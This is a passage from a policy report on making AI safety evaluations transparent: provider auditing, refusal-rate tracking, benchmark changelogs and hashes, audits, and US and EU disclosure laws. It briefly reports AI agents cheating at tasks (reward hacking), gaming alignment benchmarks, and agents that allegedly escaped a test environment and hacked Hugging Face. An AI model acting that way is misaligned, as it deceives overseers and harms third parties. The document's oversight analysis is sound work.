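Developers would close much of this gap by naming the snapshot they tested and the safeguards that were active. They would need to use the snapshot name that customers can call, and to include the test date, system prompt and numerical precision. If a score comes from a different snapshot, the developer could label it.

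### Checking from outside

Customers can check a provider's claim about which model it runs by looking for statistical traces in the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that calculates how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it. Ordinary settings, such as the amount of randomness, shift a whole batch of answers together, while answers from a substitute model stand out individually. The study tested the method on 26 honest services and six substitute models. However, the auditor needs a copy of the named model, so the method suits models that anyone can download and not closed ones like Claude.

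*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines a subtler change, in which a provider serves the right model at lower precision. Suppose the provider sends a share ε of requests to the altered version, and a share q of that version's answers give it away. To keep the chance of missing the change down to δ, an auditor needs about this many queries:

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If the provider alters half of all requests and one in ten altered answers reveals the change, an auditor who sends 60 queries has a 5% chance of missing it. If the provider alters only a tenth of requests, the auditor needs 300 queries to reach the same 5%. The study found that auditors can detect a drop from 16-bit to 4-bit weights with the right questions, though this varies by model.

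Terms of service can also discourage outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking, but only Cohere bans it explicitly, prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses against competing uses that might or might not cover a university's safety test. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

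That dispute was between rivals, and independent groups do publish tests of these companies' models, but a cautious researcher could reasonably worry about losing access. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith for research or auditing. To qualify, testers might have to be non-commercial, disclose their methods and notify the provider.

A content hash could replace some of this investigation. It is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies every deployment by its hash and lets customers run old versions, so an evaluator who noted the hash can later test the same version. This is good evidence that a commercial service can give each version a fixed identifier.

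Copying Replicate's system would not be quite enough for a closed model, because customers would still have to trust the developer to report the right hash. The hash would have to cover the system prompt, filter settings and routing rules as well as the weights. A developer could publish it without revealing any of these, and an auditor with inside access could check it against the running system.

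### Testing again after release

Outsiders who can't identify a system can still give it the same test repeatedly and watch for changes. SecureBio does this with 542 biology questions written by 15 experts. Of these, 398 ask for information that models should withhold from the general public (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*). Models should answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects. The team asks each question ten times. A reply counts as a refusal if the service blocks it, or if most of a panel of three smaller models judge that it lacks the substance the question asked for.

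On 2 July 2026 the team repeated the test on four models that it had first tested in May. These are the shares of dangerous questions that each one refused:

| Model | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The fall for GPT-5.5 is equivalent to about 59 of the 398 questions, far too many to explain by chance when the questions are identical and the model gets ten tries at each. The four models' willingness to answer harmless questions changed by at most about 2 points. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from a block by the service, but by July nearly all of them did, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter.

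Summaries can also attribute one model's result to another. SecureBio's summary for general readers, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, attributes GPT-5.5's fall to GPT-5.5 Pro.

SecureBio now runs the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, a gain of about 28 questions out of 144, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. Over roughly the same month, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on dangerous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%. In both cases the number of blocks by the service had also changed, which suggests that the filters caused the shifts.

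The Opus 5.5 result shows that a pinned model name doesn't guarantee unchanged behavior. Anthropic may well have kept its promise not to change the weights, but the service became much more willing to discuss biology within a week. Four days after the second test, Anthropic mentioned in its card for a newer model that it had continued to reduce false alarms from its safety filters. The sentence that SecureBio quotes from the card gives no date and does not name Opus 5.5. Unless Anthropic announced the change more precisely elsewhere, it was a silent update, even if most biologists would welcome it.

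Repeated testing is only a partial substitute for a proper record. BioTIER covers refusals in one subject, using single messages and no attempts to trick the model, and it doesn't check whether the answers are correct. It can detect that something changed between two dates but usually can't establish what. Nor can it show whether ordinary chatbot users saw the same change, since SecureBio tests through the interface for software developers. (Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, though Marshall and colleagues report that funders had no role in its design or analysis.)

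Developers are better placed to do this, because they know what they changed and can rerun every test in the system card. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* similarly proposes that developers regularly publish results, before and after release, on how well their models follow the developers' own documents on how the models should behave.

### Which changes to announce

Existing rules often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change but leave those words vague. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more specific triggers.

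| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores move past a threshold, refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The developer changes the system prompt, filter, routing, tools or another part around the model | Disclose the change in a log within a set time |

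Gemini's 28-point rise in refusals would set off the capability trigger under almost any threshold. The change to Opus 5.5 might not set it off if the safety test contained only dangerous questions, because the model refused those about as often as before. The component trigger would catch the Opus 5.5 change if Anthropic had changed the filter.

Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and admit that developers could game them. A company that knows which prompts are scored can keep its results on those steady while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly or letting outside testers use secret ones would make this harder but not prevent it. The component trigger is less open to gaming because it depends on what the developer did rather than on a score, but outsiders would seldom notice a missing entry.

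Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) argue in *Update Opacity* that announcing every change to a system would overload the people who use it. They give the example of a doctor who has no time to read update notes during an emergency. They recommend alerting users only when a change is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system, with different thresholds for different groups.

Auditors need a record of even minor changes, because an entry that looked trivial when the developer wrote it may later explain an odd result. A developer can serve both auditors and users by logging every change in a machine-readable format and alerting users only to changes that cross a threshold. Only two of the nine developers in the scorecard offer a machine-readable changelog. A useful entry for Opus 5.5 could have listed just the date, the model's name, the part that changed, and the before-and-after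 scores on both dangerous and harmless questions.

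## Withholding test material and letting outsiders check it

Evaluators often have good reasons not to publish a safety test's questions and answers, usually contamination, dangerous detail or trade secrets. These reasons can justify withholding much of a test, but rarely its change history.

### What secrecy protects

Once test questions are on the web, developers may train models on them, sometimes by accident. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early warning sign from 2023 in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming-contest site and none of ten recent ones. This is a reason to hide the questions but not the changelog, since an entry such as "removed 15 tasks with faulty scoring" gives a model nothing to memorize.

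A test of weapons knowledge may contain steps for making a weapon. Its changelog could reveal them too, if an entry explained which temperature in the answer key was wrong, but the evaluator can just write "corrected four answers on production methods". Tests of safeguards need more care, because readers could learn a new attack from a changelog entry while the attack still works. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how computer security handles this problem. By convention, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, then publishes after a delay that leaves time for a repair. An evaluator could similarly announce a change on the day it is made and publish the details later.

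Trade secrecy is the hardest reason for withholding material to judge from outside, because a company can also use it to hide something embarrassing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing power and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. A test's changelog seldom has to include either. Even where the law lets a developer redact trade secrets, a competitor would learn little from the date of a change, the number of questions affected and the effect on old scores.

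Hall and colleagues trace the case against secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should stay secure even if the enemy captures it. They accept that hiding a design can slow an attacker. But people who rely on secrecy get a false sense of security and lose the help of outsiders who would have found the flaws. Modern cryptographers therefore publish the design and keep only a key secret.

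The questions in a safety test are like an encryption key, and the scoring method and changelog are like the design of the encryption system. But a computer can make a new key instantly, while experts may need months to write new questions, so evaluators have more reason to guard their questions than most people have to guard a password.

### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues would keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that turns individual marks into a score. The design is a statement of what the benchmark should measure, with evidence that the scores do measure it.

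Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college entrance exam, as their model. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. AI tests are harder to keep secret, because the tester usually has to send every question to the developer's servers, where the company could log it. They therefore want evaluators to keep replacing private questions or generate new ones for each run.

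Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models in which people work towards a reward without knowing exactly how it will be calculated. In one model, hiding the weights on different measures makes people spread their effort instead of chasing a single number. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the models' assumptions, and that openness can be better when people respond to a known test by really improving.

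Their paper is inconsistent about whether scoring should be public. Its definition treats the marking rule and the formula as private, but a later passage lists scoring criteria among the things to publish. Publishing them is better for safety tests. Outsiders with METR's formula and data, for example, could recheck its time horizons even though most of the tasks are private.

The paper's main example of a public formula causing trouble is Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. A rule that every tested version must appear in the results would have prevented this, but keeping the formula secret would not have.

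Truong and colleagues expect public design to build trust, but they don't measure whether it does. They rate four benchmarks for trust themselves, giving "high" to a face-recognition test run by the US standards agency NIST and "moderate" to SEAL, a set of leaderboards from Scale AI. Both keep their test data private. Scale AI also supplies training data to AI developers, while NIST has no commercial stake in the results, so the ratings may reflect who runs each test more than what the organization publishes about it.

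### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is close to the arrangement that Truong and colleagues recommend. The company writes its own safety benchmarks and publishes results for 78 models. It keeps the questions private "so they stay out of training data", but publishes its methods, the data behind its charts, an independence policy and a dated changelog, and provides a way to report errors. The changelog entry for 2 December 2026 identifies one benchmark as version 2.0.

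Readers can understand what a score means without seeing the test questions. The reward-hacking score, for example, is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated at an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In reports dated six days apart in November, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6% and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Readers who compare the two scores have to take Gray Swan's word that both models faced the same 25 scenarios.

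Gray Swan also sells testing to the companies it ranks. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Truong and colleagues warn that a firm in this position might shape its benchmarks to favour paying clients. There is no sign that Gray Swan has done so, but readers can't check the private questions for favouritism themselves.

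Safety tests are also much harder to validate than the SAT. The College Board can compare SAT scores with the grades students earn over the next few years. Nobody can check a score for chemical-weapons misuse against real attacks, because they are too rare.

### A checkable history for a private test

An evaluator can publish the hash of a private file, a short code computed from its contents, so that anyone later given the file can check that it hasn't changed. With SHA-256, a standard method, changing one character of the file gives a completely different code. There is no known practical way to create a second file with the same code, or to recover a long, unpredictable file from its code.

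Suppose a private test consists of a single sentence. The hashes below are real, and readers can reproduce them with free software.

| Version | Hash published | Private file | First 16 of the hash's 64 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | 2 March | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| 1.0.1 | 9 June | The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

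The public log would give the version, the date, the full hash and a description of the change, "added a missing full stop". In October an auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, receive both files and compute their hashes. If the hashes matched the log, the auditor would know that the evaluator had not altered either file since publishing its hash, and could confirm that the full stop was the only change.

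The evaluator should post each hash somewhere it can't edit later, such as a public archive, so that it can't backdate them. A short or predictable file also needs a long random string added before hashing. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches. The hashed file should include the scoring code and any instructions for a grading model.

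Hashing each question separately lets the public do some of the checking. The evaluator gives every question its own random string and keeps that string until the question changes. If 12 of 200 hashes change between versions and the changelog lists only three corrections, anyone can see that the changelog is incomplete. The evaluator can also release a retired question with its string so that readers can confirm it was in the test.

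A hash can't show whether the questions were good, since any file can be hashed. It also doesn't prove that the evaluator used that file to produce the published score, or that the developer had never seen it. A dishonest evaluator could commit to five versions and later reveal only the most flattering one, unless they have to account for all five in the log. If the evaluator loses the file, nobody can check it against the hash. An auditor can address some of these problems by reading the questions and rerunning a model on them.

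### What the government institutes recommend

Many evaluators already create hashes without thinking about it, because the software that programmers use to track changes gives every saved state of the code a "commit hash". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance issued in July 2026 for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, recommends recording this hash. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan.

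The network wants evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the commit hash and all the settings, and keep full logs, including those of any model that did the grading. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should document what they changed, why, how it affected the results, and which settings they discarded. They should calculate the final score only on questions they did not use for tuning.

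It suggests three-part version numbers such as 1.0.0. The first part goes up for a significant redesign, the second for additions or adjustments and the third for bug fixes. This would have given METR's March 2026 statistical correction its own label, 1.1.1. But programmers usually treat a change in the third number as safe to ignore, and METR's correction changed the results for the strongest models, so an evaluator who adopts the scheme still has to publish how each fix affects scores.

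The guidance mostly covers what to record and keep, so an evaluator could follow nearly all of it and publish very little. It also leaves out red-teaming, tests of safeguards and human uplift trials.

### Whether audits should come first

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for independent auditors with deep access to companies' private information. They say publication alone can't produce calibrated trust, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and security testers under strict terms, and other people rely on what those auditors and testers conclude.

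Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance in AI auditing and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more private information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

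Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted one. Audit reports need a version history as well. METR set a good example in May 2026, when it published both the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, each with an appendix on the differences.

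Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that, for the risk of humans losing control of AI, talk of verifying and auditing is "putting the cart before the horse". An auditor can only verify a claim that is precise enough to be false, and Cotra argues that companies' claims about this risk are not that precise. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. An auditor's verdict would then just add another private judgement to the company's.

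Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy safety practices that work. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help set standards, and readers could tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra still values auditing and accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR, where Cotra works, did not publish its prompts or code for a recent incident investigation.

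The strength of Cotra's objection depends on the claim being audited. An auditor can now check a claim as precise as "The model scored 41% on version 1.1 with its safeguards off" by matching the hash, reading the questions and running the test again. "The risk of losing control is low" is too vague to audit. The objection is therefore strong against certifying a developer as safe, but weak against checking its version history.

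### METR's redacted study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, is a hard case for both positions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

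Anthropic alone decided which non-public information to redact. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

| Evidence | What readers got |
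|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same estimate under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the speed-up due to AI | METR's own guess, about 80% |
| Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress | Redacted |
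| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Redacted |
| Split of computing power between capabilities and safety | None; Anthropic dropped the planned check midway |

The public evidence is consistent with the pace of progress having barely increased or nearly tripled. METR's reasons for estimating that it roughly doubled are partly in the redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, which is the situation Cotra warned about. Readers could at least check for conflicts of interest, because METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

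The study also supports Brundage and colleagues, because METR found something that no outside reader could have. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a speedup of more than twofold was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

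METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outside access doesn't always lead to such heavy redaction. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. That report was about AI agents going rogue inside companies, whereas the November study was about how fast a company can improve its models, which is close to a trade secret. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

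That argument gets weaker as rivals catch up, so each redaction should have a review date. METR already lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could add a review date to each item and publish a hash of the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the redactions were acceptable in exchange for the study, but urges Congress to obtain the full version. If Congress obtained it, or Anthropic released it years later, a hash from November 2026 would show whether anyone had changed the text since.

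## What the law requires developers to publish

Developers and evaluators chose to publish most of the records described so far, but laws now require some disclosure from the largest developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive federal bill was still before Congress in mid-November.

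### California

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text.

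A large developer has to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is a written policy that sets its risk thresholds and precautions. It also has to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report, which can be a system card, summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

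The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control. A test of how a chatbot treats someone in distress would normally fall outside this definition, as would most tests of persuasion.

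Developers also largely control when a new report is due. Each developer's own framework describes how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so a new filter or system prompt may never count, and unannounced updates can remain legal. The reporting duty begins only at deployment, which means making the model available to third parties. For models used inside the company, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The state's public records law does not give outsiders access to these summaries.

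The legislature declared in the act's findings that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit" from access to information about what frontier models can do, but the act cites no evidence for this.

### New York

New York copied much of California's text word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter in one respect, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and California's law does not include the words "in detail".

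New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

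New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years, but it covers ownership and contact details, not tests. The office can also make rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider additional publication requirements, so it could try to require a changelog for safety evaluations without a new statute.

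### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, carry out and document adversarial testing, and keep up-to-date technical documentation that includes the results. Most of this information goes to regulators. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can request the documentation, while the public is entitled mainly to a summary of the training data.

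A code of practice from July 2025 gives more specific instructions. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, a company gives the AI Office a Model Report on each covered model. It has to update the report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. More training, new tools or evidence that the original evaluations were unsound could do this. The company normally also updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It publishes summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

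| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force; Commission can fine providers since August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
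| Public documents | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results | Same | Training-data summary; under the code, summaries of the framework and Model Report where necessary |
| New report for a changed model | When "substantially modified" | Same | When the case for acceptable risk is materially undermined |
| Changed framework | Publish it with a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Same | Send it to the AI Office with a changelog |
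| Redactions | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons; the developer must describe and justify them and keep the original for five years | Same | Public summaries can leave out sensitive security and commercial details |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

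For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million (0.005% of revenue), while the EU's is $600 million (3%). Requiring developers to describe each redaction may help outsiders more than the American fines do, because outsiders can at least learn what kind of information is missing.

### Does any of them require the history of a test?

None of these rules requires developers to publish an evaluation's version history, their reasons for dropping an evaluation, or a full statement of what a result doesn't show. The EU's code comes closest, but its detailed requirements apply to documents that developers send to the AI Office.

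| Text | History of an evaluation | Reason for dropping one | Limits of a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No; only summaries of assessments and their results, §22757.12(c)(2) | No; a justification is due only for material framework changes, §22757.12(b)(2) | Not directly; a ban on materially misleading statements, §22757.12(e) |
| RAISE Act | No; same summaries, §1421(3)(b) | No; same rule, §1421(2)(b) | Not directly; same ban, §1421(4) |
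| AI Act | No; documentation must be current, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Partly, to regulators: the method for identifying limitations, Annex XI, section 2 |
| Safety chapter of the code | Partly, to regulators: a changelog for the Model Report, Measure 7.6 | Only if dropping it leads to an updated report, Measure 7.6 | Partly, to regulators: conditions that would overturn the conclusion, Measure 7.2; test methods and comparisons, Measure 7.3 |

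The code requires a changelog that gives a version number, a date, and how and why the report changed. A good changelog for a test would contain much the same information, but this one only has to record changes to the report. If a company replaced its biology test between two models, each model could have its own first report, and neither report would need an entry explaining the switch.

The code does better on limits. Companies must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their case that the risk is acceptable. This resembles the STREAM criterion that a report state what would have falsified its conclusion. All three reports scored in 2025 failed that criterion. Companies must also describe how they brought out the model's abilities and, where possible, compare its scores with human ones. Outsiders would learn a great deal if companies put the same material in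 their system cards.

In the United States, the ban on misleading statements might indirectly make developers disclose some changes. Suppose a developer makes a biological weapons test harder, and its new model scores lower only for that reason. If the developer knows this but announces that the model is less able to help with biological weapons, an attorney general could argue that the announcement was materially misleading. But both laws exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and without a changelog few outsiders would know that the test had changed.

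### Changing the policy and changing the test

All three regimes treat a change to a developer's framework as more important than a change to its tests. The framework sets out what the developer will do if a model reaches a given level, such as adding safeguards, and the tests are used to judge whether the model has reached it. Changing either one can lead to the same release decision.

xAI's policy, for example, allowed deployment only if a model's dishonesty rate on MASK was below 50%. If xAI raised that limit to 60% under SB 53, it would probably have to publish the new framework and justify the change within 30 days. If it instead kept the limit but changed what counts as a lie on MASK, SB 53 would not expressly require an explanation. A prosecutor might argue that the new scoring rule was a material change to the framework, but the law doesn't settle the point.

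Anthropic lowered the warning cutoff for its virus-protocol trial and explained the change in a system card. SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments and results, so another developer could make a similar change and argue that it didn't have to explain it to the public.

A developer can also avoid the rule on framework changes by putting less detail in its framework. Changing a test, version or passing score named in the framework may require a public justification, but a developer that promises only "appropriate evaluations" can replace every test without editing the framework. New York's requirement to describe thresholds "in detail" may discourage such vague wording, depending on how strictly the state interprets the requirement.

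### Complaints and lawsuits in 2026

No reported enforcement action in 2026 appears to have been based on a missing or altered evaluation report. The closest thing was a public accusation that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made against OpenAI in September.

In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that committed it to assessing each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and giving it a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counts this as at least three violations of SB 53.

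OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations.

The accusation looks fairly strong on the reported facts. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it should arguably have included them in its public summary of results. If it never assigned them, it seems not to have followed its own framework. OpenAI could answer that its Preparedness ratings were the required results, but the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those ratings would not cover one of the four categories.

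If a court agreed that there were three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million under California's law and $7 million under New York's. Before New York's law was amended, its maximum would have been $70 million.

The Midas Project made an earlier accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards against misalignment at that level, and said the company didn't appear to have them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had said in the model's system card that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

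OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, but concluded from substitute tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The decision to release the model without those safeguards therefore depended on a clarified rule and an indirect measurement. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a justification for the clarification if it counts as a material change to the framework, but no such rule covers the choice of substitute tests.

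The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a watchdog that finds a missing result can publicize it but can't sue the developer under that law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. Barmann reports that the legal grounds are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

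*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, even an attorney general had trouble getting a full account of what happened during testing. A transparency report might not have helped, since it isn't due until a model is deployed.

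The same month, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over similar incidents. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out their case, which also uses that law. Private groups can invoke it in some circumstances. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

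### What developers disclosed voluntarily

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, an assessment of developers' safety frameworks scored companies anywhere from 0% to 77% on disclosure of results. A common minimum could therefore greatly change what the least open companies publish while requiring little of the most open ones.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, found a similar spread in its December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The index scores openness about everything from training data to a model's effects on society, so IBM's 95 is not a grade for its safety testing.

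The average on that index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some developers had become less open, but the index had also revised its questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Scoring the same companies on both sets of questions would show how much of the fall came from the new questions, as a linking run does for a benchmark.

Scoring the frameworks again with the same criteria would be a reasonable first test of whether SB 53 has raised the minimum. Companies below the revenue threshold could be a rough comparison group, though they differ from large developers in many other ways.

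### Box-ticking and the common minimum

Compulsory reports can easily become a formality. Once a document has legal consequences, lawyers have reason to remove anything specific enough to be wrong. SB 53 makes this worse by leaving the content of the framework largely to the developer. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor, since a company can basically choose its own safety plan and then has to be honest about it. OpenAI faced the September accusation because it had promised risk tiers, and a developer that had promised nothing that specific would have been harder to accuse.

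The main reply is that readers can't compare developers unless they all report some of the same things. California's legislature accepted this when it found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law it passed standardizes only the topics developers must cover. One developer can publish a score with the test version, the safeguards and the margin of error, while another writes only that it assessed the risk as acceptable. Both can argue that they have supplied a summary. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach".

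*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. The evidence is supposed to inform later policy. The American Enterprise Institute argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into law, since a statute that named SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have been out of date within months.

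That argument is much weaker against requiring a changelog, because a rule could leave developers free to choose their tests and still make them publish a full entry whenever they change or drop one. Official lists of retired benchmarks could come later, if at all.

Developers could still write uninformative entries, such as giving "improved methodology" as the reason for every change. But a version number or an old score is harder to make meaningless than a paragraph about responsible development, and an auditor with access to the test files can check it. Journalists and rivals could also easily spot when a developer leaves the effect on earlier scores blank.

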